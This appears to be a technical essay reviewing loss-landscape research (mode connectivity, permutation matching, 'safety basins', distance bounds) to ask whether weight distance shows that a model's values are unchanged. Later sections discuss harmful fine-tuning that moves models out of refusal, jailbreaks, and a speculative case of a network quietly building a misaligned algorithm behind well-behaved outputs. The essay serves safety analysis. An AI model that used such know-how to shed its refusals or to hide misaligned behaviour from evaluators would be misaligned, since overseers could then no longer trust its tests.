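$$B(a,b) = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[L(\theta_t) - \big((1-t)L(a) + t\,L(b)\big)\Big]$$

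The network with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) from the previous section outputs 11 at $x = 1$, and so do its swapped and rescaled copies. If 11 is the correct answer and the loss is the squared error, all three networks have zero loss.

| Other end of the line | Distance | Output at the midpoint | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped copy (2, 1, 4, 3) | 2 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled copy (100, 2, 0.03, 4) | 99.04 | 84.5 | about 5,400 |

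The midpoint between the network and its swapped copy is (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), which averages each unit with one that has a different function. So a barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently, and researchers usually match the networks' units before measuring the barrier.

Linear connectivity is also not transitive. In a chain of models where each is connected to the next, the first and last may still have a barrier between them. Suppose a network outputs $w_1w_2x$ and the correct answer is always 0. The weight settings (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) all have zero loss, and there is no barrier between the first and second or between the second and third. But halfway between the first and third, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the squared error at $x = 1$ is 1/16.

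### Two runs from one starting point

The standard test for linear mode connectivity comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order and with different random changes to the images. Then they measured the error at 30 points along the line between the two trained networks. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable from step $k$. They averaged over nine pairs of runs for each setting.

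When the copies split at the very start, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights. All of the networks became stable later:

| Network | Images | When it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of the way through training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
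| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks, giving the copies a full training run after the split, and found barriers indistinguishable from those in the first test.

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between the connected copies was more than half the distance a network travels during its entire training. As $k$ increased, the distance fell smoothly, with no visible change at the point where the barrier disappeared. Frankle and colleagues warn that there is "not necessarily any relationship" between Euclidean distance and how similarly two networks function.

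Connectivity did not track how similarly the networks functioned very well either. Copies of the full networks disagreed about roughly the same number of test images whether or not there was a barrier between them. Pruned networks, from which Frankle and colleagues had removed most of the weights, disagreed less when there was no barrier. Two pruned copies of ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images with a barrier between them and about 350 without one. Part of that drop came from better accuracy, since two networks that are both right must agree, but the disagreements also fell from 50% to 21% of the largest number possible at those error rates.

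In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness from training. They made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. For a ResNet-20 at the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights reliably led to a large barrier between the trained networks. Changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

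Permutation matching did not reduce these barriers. A better matching method might reduce them, but the copies also differed in their internal responses to the same images, so the tiny changes had probably led to different functions and not just to a different order of units. Early training of this kind expands a negligible gap between two networks into a large one. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but neither eliminated the barriers caused by the earliest changes.

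Pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model with billions of weights, on mathematics problems.

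In these experiments, pairs of small image classifiers that ended farther apart had larger barriers, and the correlation was strong. The fine-tuned language models showed little or no correlation. Distance may therefore be a poor guide to barriers in the kind of model that alignment arguments are mostly about.

### The permutation conjecture

The straight line between two networks trained independently from different random weights almost always crosses a high loss barrier. In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this is mainly because their units are in different orders. If the networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's units should make the barrier small with high probability. Training would then find essentially the same basin every time, apart from the order of the units.

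The matching methods in *Git Re-Basin* gave the best-known support for the conjecture, but only for very wide networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4 before permutations removed the barrier.

Permuting units is not enough to create an easy straight path between two transformers. Theus and colleagues measured barriers between small vision transformers, which classify images, and between two of their small GPT-2 models.

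| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers became fully connected once the method could also rotate the residual stream, but the language models did not. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means that a blended model gives the correct next word, on geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability that the original models give it. Without matching, the fraction is about one seventy-seventh. Trained matching shows that a well-connected copy exists, but it selects the copy for low loss between the models, which is what the barrier then measures.

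Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, extended the finding to mixture-of-experts models, in which a gate sets how much each of many subnetworks, called experts, contributes to the output for a given input. Reordering the experts doesn't change the model's output if the gate's weights are reordered to match. Neither does adding the same vector to the gate's weights for every expert, because the gate uses a softmax, as a language model does after its output matrix. After matching both the experts and the units inside them, Tran and colleagues found linear mode connectivity in several versions of the architecture.

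More recent work suggests that permutations matter less than the conjecture implies. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without any matching and found that the barrier nearly disappears if the networks are wide enough. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, averaging two networks lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and raised the loss by 0.087. With permutation matching, accuracy fell by 5.1 points and the loss rose by 0.173. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also did little harm.

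The explanation matters for what connectivity can show. In a very wide network, each layer responds strongly to only a few of the many possible directions in its input, and two independent networks seldom use the same ones. An averaged layer can therefore carry both networks' signals side by side, each at half strength. After $L$ layers, the output at the midpoint is approximately

$$f_{\text{mid}}(x) \approx \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^L \big(f_a(x) + f_b(x)\big)$$

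The averaged network thus picks the same class as an ensemble, which adds the scores of two separate networks. The factor $(1/2)^L$ makes the averaged network's scores too small, so Ito and colleagues scaled them back up before calculating the loss. The effect disappeared when they used weaker weight decay, which leaves each layer responding to more directions.

An ensemble can work well even if its members use different methods. Suppose one classifier recognizes animals by their shape and the other by the background. On ordinary photographs they agree, so adding their scores doesn't change the answer. For very wide networks, a low barrier may therefore show only that two networks don't interfere with each other. It gives little reason to think they would agree about an animal against an unusual background, such as a camel on a beach.

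Narrower networks can also connect without matching if the architecture gives each unit a fixed role. Bürgin and colleagues explain when this happens in terms of how long a unit's trainable weight vector must be to compute a given feature. In an ordinary layer, this length is the same for every unit. If some weights are fixed at random values, one unit may need a longer vector than another to compute the same feature. Weight decay favours assigning the feature to a unit that needs a shorter vector, so separate runs tend to put the same feature in the same unit. This works only if the required lengths differ enough on the inputs the layer actually receives.

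Connectivity also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW with the newer Muon. Straight lines between their GPT-2 models crossed a substantial barrier, but curved paths with low loss connected the models, even when different optimizers had trained them. For wide enough networks with one hidden layer, they proved that all the zero-loss solutions satisfying a given optimizer's implicit constraint on the weights form a single connected region. They also constructed a narrow network for which AdamW and Muon reach solutions that no path can connect without a rise in loss.

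### Networks that rely on different cues

Two networks can do equally well on a task for different reasons, and those reasons determine what they do in unusual cases. If loss barriers separated networks that succeed for different reasons, connectivity would reflect something much closer to values than test scores do.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such barriers among 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words will get the second case wrong. A test called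 HANS consists of cases designed to expose such shortcuts.

Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models and used these numbers to sort the models into two clusters. They did the same for models that detect duplicate questions and for models that judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task and measure | Ordinary test: larger cluster | Ordinary test: smaller cluster | Diagnostic test: larger cluster | Diagnostic test: smaller cluster |
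|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, correlation with correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On the inference task, the clusters differed by half a point on the ordinary test and by about 20 points on the diagnostic one. The 12 models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, while the other 88 were more sensitive to its structure. The duplicate-question models showed a similar pattern of barriers, and longer training did not remove the split between their clusters. Models near the border sometimes moved to the larger cluster, but those near the middle of the smaller one became more firmly part of it.

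*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the models by their barriers as essentially equivalent to sorting them by their diagnostic scores. That seems too strong. Models in the larger cluster got only 30% of the diagnostic cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of them probably did no better than the best model in the smaller cluster, which got about 16% right.

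The other tasks give weaker support. For duplicate questions, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test. The gap was larger on the ordinary test, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. For grammar, the smaller cluster contained only one of the 48 models. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the inference experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, they found barriers about as large but no clear clusters.

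Juneja and colleagues report a result in their appendix that supports weight distance: plain Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned BERT models also produced strong clusters that predicted the diagnostic scores. They raise the possibility that distance is the property that matters most and that barriers only force the models apart. The models all started from the same pretrained weights, so no reordering or rescaling inflated the distances between them.

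In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the cues available to a network. In one experiment, they added a small coloured box to photographs from CIFAR-10 and placed it according to the correct class, so a network could classify a picture by its content or by the position of the box. To find out which cue a network used, they moved the box to a random position, removed it, or kept it and replaced the picture. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes leave the performance of both unaffected.

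A network trained with boxes and one trained without them were mechanistically dissimilar. No straight low-loss path connected them, even after permutation matching, but a simple curved path was easy to find. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks without linear connectivity, after allowing for symmetries, must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. The conjecture can't hold for every possible pair of networks. Ainsworth and colleagues' two small classifiers give the same output everywhere on a square, but were built so that no permutation would produce a low-loss line between them. Gradient descent may rarely find such pairs.

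Lubana and colleagues also used the box experiment to test what fine-tuning changes. They trained a ResNet-18 on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without one. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate generally left the network connected to its starting point. Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, trains the network to have a barrier between itself and its starting point and to respond alike to pictures with and without a box.

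| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Wrong picture, box in the position for the labelled class | 90.1% | 8.8% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on pictures without a box. When a picture has a box, the first network follows it almost regardless of what the picture contains. If we think of the box as a signal of what an evaluator wants to see, the first network looks cured of following that signal on the fine-tuning data but still follows it when it appears.

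The second network needed both parts of the method. The barrier moved it away from its old solution, and the other term determined which new solution it reached. The method was also less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and where a box in the right position still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%.

Both studies support inferring that two networks differ if there is a barrier between them, at least for networks produced by training and after accounting for symmetries, but neither supports inferring that they are similar if the barrier is low. Lubana and colleagues explicitly leave open that networks with different mechanisms may be linearly connected, and they point out that any two solutions of a purely linear model are linearly connected.

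### Whether one basin holds one algorithm

The online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that one basin can contain more than one algorithm, so a network may enter a basin before it has settled on a way of solving its task. The essay's evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

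The best-studied case is a small network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inside of such a network and found that the parts for a general method start to form almost at the beginning of training. Memorization still determines nearly all of the output for a long time while the general method develops, so the visible drop in the loss mainly reflects whichever algorithm currently dominates. Because the test score improves late and abruptly, the network seems to leave a memorizing basin and switch suddenly to a general method, even though that method has been forming throughout most of training.

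The essay's lesson for alignment is that a network might gradually build a misaligned algorithm while a well-behaved one still produces its outputs. This part of the argument is openly speculative, and the essay includes the caveat that large language models may not behave like a small network with far more weights than its task requires.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that Juneja and Lubana had found models in the same basin only when they generalized alike. Another replied that those results concern straight paths, and that curved paths connect even dissimilar models. A third defended the original claim that each basin holds one algorithm, using a stricter definition under which two points share a basin only if they implement exactly the same algorithm. That definition makes the claim true automatically, and it means that a network enters a new basin whenever it adds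 a small mechanism.

If a basin is defined by nearly constant performance, as it is here, the essay's conclusion holds. But grokking happens within one network as it trains, so it doesn't contradict the finding that barriers separated some finished networks with different strategies. Grokking shows that a network can contain a second way of solving its task before that second way has much effect on the loss.

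### Why low loss does not guarantee constant values

A model with two weights shows the problem in its simplest form. It scores plans by

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a plan is good for the user and −1 if it is bad, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the user will approve of it and −1 if not. Suppose that users approve of exactly the good plans in the training data, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every example, and that the correct score is $x_1$. The weights (1, 0) score plans by whether they are good for the user, and (0, 1) by whether the user will approve. Both give the correct score on every training example, as does every point $(1-t, t)$ between them, so the loss is zero along the whole path and there is no barrier.

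A plan that is bad for the user but that the user will approve of scores $-(1-t) + t = 2t - 1$, which rises from −1 at one end of the line to 1 at the other. The model's recommendation therefore reverses along the path, even though the training loss never changes. More data of the same kind would not help, since the two cues would still agree in every example.

Real networks show the same pattern. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between a BERT model that relied on shared words and one that was more sensitive to structure. The ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along this path, while the loss on the diagnostic cases rose to a peak. Zhang and colleagues report that a blend of models from two optimizers can do better on unfamiliar data, so behaviour outside the training data changes along such paths too.

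Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If a model changes its response to one input in 100,000, and this adds 10 to the loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.0001. The barriers that Ito and colleagues treat as close to zero range from 0.013 to 0.087, more than a hundred times as much, so no practical measurement of a barrier would detect the change.

One could instead measure something closer to values along the line, such as how often each blend of the two networks refuses harmful requests. Lubana and colleagues propose a strict version of this for cues, called mechanistic connectivity, which requires the loss to stay low on every altered version of the data. This is much better evidence, but it covers only the alterations that someone thought of. It also makes the path largely unnecessary, because testing the two models directly shows whether they respond alike to those alterations.

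Barriers may still help researchers decide which models to test. In the BERT experiments, barriers measured on the training data alone predicted the diagnostic scores. A large barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same weights is therefore a reason to look for a difference in behaviour, even if no test for it exists yet.

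## Changes of equal size in different directions

Weight distance is most likely to be informative between models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because they have no shuffled units to inflate it. Even then, the length of an update is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. For example, a network of 100 layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, multiplies its input by every weight in turn, so it outputs 1 at $x = 1$. Its weight vector has length 10, and every change in the table has length 0.1.

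| Change to the weights | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Raise every weight by 0.01 | 2.70 |
| Lower every weight by 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Raise one weight by 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Raise half the weights by 0.01 and lower the rest by 0.01 | 0.995 |

The changes compound when they all push the output the same way and nearly cancel when they push in opposite ways. Choosing their signs at random would usually change the output by 10% or less, so a test with random changes would make this network look much more stable than it is.

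### Basins of safety and capability

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights in random directions. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its length. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted a reply as unsafe if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The models kept refusing near the original weights but abruptly stopped beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues called the region where the models still refused the "safety basin". Scores on exam questions in mathematics, history and policy, by contrast, declined gradually from their peak at the original weights. After a change of more than half the weights' length, the models were completely broken.

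Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, also found basins for other abilities. They measure random changes by the noise scale $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the random number added to each weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, more than 90% of random directions left the safety score intact at $\sigma = 0.01$. They propose that pretraining creates a basin of basic capability, and that later training creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety.

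This conflicts with Peng and colleagues' view that the basin shape is unique to safety. The two groups may disagree partly because they sampled at different resolutions. Peng and colleagues took only 20 steps along each direction, so they could easily have missed a narrow flat region around the original weights.

Whether a basin appears also depends on the scoring. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored each answer as a pass or a fail, but not when they measured how likely the model was to give an answer. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and a change in the weights lowers this to 60%. If testers always take the model's most probable next word, as Peng and colleagues did, the model still refuses and its score doesn't change. In ordinary use, where the next word is drawn at random, the model would comply 40 times in 100 attempts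 instead of once. A safety score can therefore stay flat while the disposition it is supposed to measure changes a lot.

A safety basin also depends on which requests the testers choose. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals, on one of the Llama 2 chat models, and four worked on the original weights. Slightly changing the weights at random could make the jailbreaks much less successful, even though the model's response to plain harmful requests stayed the same. This improvement occurred inside the basin, where the usual safety score did not change.

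### Worst-case directions and the directions of fine-tuning

Random changes are a mild test because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction one might care about. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Adding noise of scale $\sigma$ to $n$ weights moves the model a distance of about

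$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

Adding independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.003$ to each of a network's 7 billion weights moves the network a distance of about 251 in parameter space, but typically only about 0.003 along any one chosen direction.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests until its weights have moved 0.02 in one particular direction. Random noise of length 251 would make it stop refusing less than once in ten billion tries. A deliberate change of length 0.02 in that direction would do so every time, though it is less than a ten-thousandth as long. Someone who tested this model with noise would conclude that it sits in a wide safety basin, which is true in nearly every direction but not in that one.

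Real models seem to have directions of this kind. Chen and colleagues looked for the most damaging directions and compared moves along them with random moves of the same length. The worst-case moves ruined the safety score almost at once. The later version of their paper, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reports that harmful fine-tuning moves a model in nearly worst-case directions. It also argues that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as the model stays inside the basin. That is reasonable if benign fine-tuning affects those abilities as a random change would, but a developer can't tell whether it does from the length of the update.

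Peng and colleagues tracked two chat models during fine-tuning. Training on a small set of harmful examples moved the models out of their safety basins, and they then complied with most harmful requests. When the training data contained as many safe examples as harmful ones, the models stayed inside their basins and kept refusing such requests. The basin helps describe these results, but the content of the data determined whether training moved the models out of it.

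The basin extends farther in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) compared the direction in which safety training had moved a model with a harmful direction nearly perpendicular to it. The model stayed safe over a much greater distance along the safety-training direction. A single radius short enough to be safe in the harmful direction would badly understate how far the model can safely move in others.

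Even if a random change tells us little about where a model will break, the average effect of such changes might reveal something about the model's values. The research organization EleutherAI tested this idea on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. It hypothesized that a model that plans strategically might depend on more delicate mechanisms, so that adding noise to its weights would change its behaviour more. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, but the difference was too unreliable to tell the two apart. Adding noise to the models' internal signals instead did separate them. EleutherAI concluded that parameters are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable". The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because it measured averages over random directions, and a few exceptional directions could matter a great deal without affecting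 such an average.

### A random update as long as the real one

The most direct test replaces the weight changes from a model's training with random changes of the same size. Altaf did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. Its post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) changed its weights by 12.7% of their length. Altaf gave each weight matrix a random update exactly as long as its real one, then tested the models on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

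| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model with a random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base model with the real update's strengths in random directions | 5.8% |
| Released assistant (base model with the real update) | 64.5% |
| Released assistant with a random update | 11.9% |

A real update is stronger in some directions than in others, whereas plain noise is spread evenly, so the even spread might have caused the damage. To test this, Altaf built an update with exactly the same set of strengths as the real one but with random directions (third row). It did just as much damage.

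The base models saw eight worked examples before answering, while the assistants used their normal chat format. When Altaf added the real update to the base model but kept the base model's format, accuracy was only 19.9%. Most of those answers hit the length limit because the model wrote long, chat-style explanations. Of the answers it finished, 42% were right, compared with 7 to 8% with a random update and 63% for the unchanged base model. The real update is clearly less destructive than noise of the same length, but the 60-point gap between the released assistant and the randomly changed models partly reflects this difference in format.

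Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text would reverse the ranking. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The random update raised it from 18.1 to 33.1. The real update raised it to 50.1, because an assistant no longer predicts ordinary text well. Both updates moved the model the same distance in weight space, but the real one changed its behaviour more on Wikipedia articles and the random one changed it more on mathematics problems.

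Altaf's own training runs give a comparison closer to values, in which two updates of equal length had different effects on a model's preferences. One run trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show the better one. A second run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. Both updates had a length of 1.37. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time (74% in a repeat with another sample of the data), while the second was at chance (51%).

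The lengths of Altaf's other runs on this model depend more on the amount of training than on what the data could teach.

| Training data | Training steps | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 1,840 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1,910 | 12.1 |
| Wikipedia articles with the words in random order | 1,920 | 12.3 |
| Python code | 680 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer run | 1,820 | 10.1 |
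| Preference pairs, correct labels | 570 | 1.37 |
| Preference pairs, half of the labels swapped | 570 | 1.37 |

Training on scrambled text moved the weights farther than training on instructions did, even though scrambled text can teach a model little beyond how common each word is. The preference runs made small changes to the weights, probably largely because they were short and used a quarter of the learning rate.

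The stages of a real development process need the same caution. For the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, Altaf measured how far each stage of post-training moved the weights, relative to their length:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 9.8%
- training on preferences, 0.4%
- reinforcement learning, 0.3%

Almost all of the movement in the weights happened in the first stage. This doesn't show that the last two stages hardly affected what the model favours, because Altaf measured weights rather than behaviour, the short distances may reflect cautious training settings, and research on emergent misalignment has found broad changes in behaviour after small updates.

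### Fragile small models and robust large ones

Qwen3-0.6B broke down under noise 12.7% as long as its weight vector, while Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing harmful requests under noise that was probably larger relative to its weights. If a model's weights are typically around 0.02 in size, a noise scale of 0.01 is a 50% change. Much of the contrast seems to come from model size. Chen and colleagues found larger basins in larger models and none in a model with 0.5 billion weights, which is close to the size of Altaf's Qwen3-0.6B. Peng and colleagues also found wider safety basins in larger models.

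The two experiments also measured different things. A model has to get several steps right in a row to solve a mathematics problem, but it can refuse a request with a stock phrase. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that scores stayed flat only up to a noise scale of about 0.001 to 0.0015 and that coding accuracy had fallen to zero by 0.006. They use different noise scales in different parts of the paper, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with the safety result at 0.01. If they are comparable, the model keeps its safety score at a noise level where it can no longer write working code. Such a model may be unable to give much useful help with a harmful request, in which case its safety score isn't good evidence that its values have survived.

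Altaf's test used one model and one task. The real update to Qwen3-8B was 8.4% as long as its weight vector, and it would be useful to test how random noise of that size affects the model. The other results suggest that the larger model would be harmed less, but they don't suggest that it would be unharmed.

Large models also have better versions of themselves nearby. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise at a scale of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and tested 1,000 random variants of each. They wanted to know how often a random change $\varepsilon$ raises the score $s$ of a model with weights $\theta$ by at least some margin $m$:

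$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

This probability increased steadily with model size. Most changes made the small models worse, while the large models had many improved variants nearby.

The improved variants were better at some tasks but not others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, to see whether the same ones did well on all of them. The larger the model, the less the rankings agreed. One variant might improve in mathematics and get worse in chemistry, while another at almost the same distance might do the opposite. This variety seems to come from varied pretraining. In a much smaller network trained to continue curves, random changes produced many different continuations if the network had learned several kinds of curve, and nearly identical ones if it had learned only straight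 lines.

Gan and Isola tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 variants and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, but the 50 variants need 50 times as much computation to answer a question. Part of the gain was only in formatting: for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, 19.0% of the GSM8K problems became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, and 12.3% because the model had fixed a wrong answer. Many good variants exist, but the best way to search for them is unsettled. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared this kind of search with one restricted to a few fixed directions, and each did better in two of four trials.

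These specialists are hard to reconcile with the basin Chen and colleagues describe, in which models "perform nearly identically", unless the two results concern different levels of detail. Gan and Isola suggest that a landscape can be flat overall but uneven for each task. For example, a variant that gains three points in mathematics and loses three in chemistry keeps the same average. They also suggest that nearby variants may differ in personality, but they did not test this. If variants do differ in personality, an average safety score could stay the same while particular dispositions change in opposite directions.

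### How much change a given distance allows

A mathematical bound covers every direction, including the worst, whereas experiments can try only some. The second test for weight distance requires a bound of the form $V \le K \cdot D$.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this form. Let $s(\theta)$ be a model's score on some test, between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't apply to this score itself but to the smoothed score $S(\theta)$, the average score of all the models one gets by adding random noise of scale $\sigma$ to the weights. If an update $\Delta\theta$ changes the weights, then

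$$S(\theta) - S(\theta + \Delta\theta) \le \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

The constant $K$ is therefore $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, which depends only on the noise scale $\sigma$ and is about 133 at $\sigma = 0.003$. Under this bound, an update of length 0.0075 could lower the score by 1, its full range, so the bound doesn't constrain the effect of longer updates.

A second theorem is tighter. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse function. Then

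$$S(\theta + \Delta\theta) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(\theta)) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a smoothed score of 0.99 and the same noise scale, this guarantees at least 0.91 after an update of length 0.003, 0.63 after 0.006 and 0.25 after 0.009. Beyond a distance of about 0.01, the guarantee is uninformative. A typical random change at this noise scale has length 251, about 25,000 times that limit. The real fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues list covered distances from 0.07 to 359, so even the shortest was about seven times the limit.

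More noise would extend the guarantee, since the guaranteed distance is proportional to $\sigma$. Covering an update of length 0.07 would take a noise scale of about 0.021. But the guarantee also requires a high smoothed score, and coding accuracy had already fallen to zero at a noise scale of 0.006. More noise also wouldn't change the ratio of the typical random change to the guaranteed distance. The typical random change has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of weights, and the guaranteed distance is a few times $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ cancels and the ratio grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

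The tighter bound can't be improved using the same information, because the imaginary model that stops refusing once its weights have moved far enough in one direction meets it exactly. That model can have the same average score under noise as a model with no such direction, so the bound has to allow for both. A stronger guarantee would need more information about how the particular network works.

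The smoothing also limits the guarantee, because developers deploy one set of weights rather than an average over random variants, and the two can behave differently. For example, Peng and colleagues' jailbreaks worked better on the original weights than on some slightly changed ones. The guarantee would apply fully only to a system that added fresh noise to its weights each time it ran.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, take a different approach and follow a change through the layers. Their theorem covers plain networks, in which each of $L$ layers multiplies by a matrix $W_k$ and then applies an activation function. Let $r_k$ be the relative change in layer $k$, which is the length of the change in $W_k$ divided by the length of $W_k$. If the new network is $\tilde f$, then for every nonzero input $x$

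$$\frac{\|\tilde f(x) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} \le C^L\,\big[(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2)\cdots(1 + r_L) - 1\big], \qquad C = \frac{\beta\kappa^2}{\alpha}$$

If each of 100 layers changes by 1%, the bracket is $1.01^{100} - 1 \approx 1.70$, so the output could change by up to 170%. The network with 100 weights of 1 reaches this bound when every weight rises by 0.01. The example shows why Bernstein and colleagues multiply the layers' relative changes together instead of using one Euclidean length for the whole network. A change of the same Euclidean length in a single layer moved the output by only 10%.

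The bound is so loose for realistic networks because of the factor in front. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the least and greatest amounts by which the activation function can scale its input, and the condition number $\kappa$ limits how much more strongly a matrix amplifies one direction than another. The factor is 1 when $\alpha = \beta$ and $\kappa = 1$, but that requires every matrix to amplify all directions equally. Trained matrices have condition numbers well above 1.1, and even with $\kappa = 1.1$ and $\alpha = \beta$, the factor for 100 layers is $1.21^{100}$, or about 190 million, and the bound allows the output to change to more than 300 million times its original size.

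The theorem doesn't cover some common cases. It requires both the weights and the update to have finite condition numbers, and a LoRA update doesn't, because it leaves most directions of a matrix unchanged. ReLU doesn't meet the condition on $\alpha$, because it turns every negative input into zero. Bernstein and colleagues approximate ReLU by setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half. The theorem also doesn't describe transformers, which have attention and a residual stream.

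The rapid growth with depth also appears in experiments, so it is not just an artefact of the proof. Bernstein and colleagues trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network to recognize handwritten digits, then moved their weights along the gradient. The loss rose roughly exponentially with the relative size of the change in the 16-layer network, and much less in the 2-layer one.

Both bounds are loose because they must hold for the worst update of a given length, and the updates that training produces are usually far from the worst. Bernstein and colleagues' bound must also hold for every input. A tighter version would still limit changes in outputs rather than changes in values. For example, if a model scores two plans at 5.01 and 5.00, lowering the first score by a quarter of a percent reverses its recommendation.

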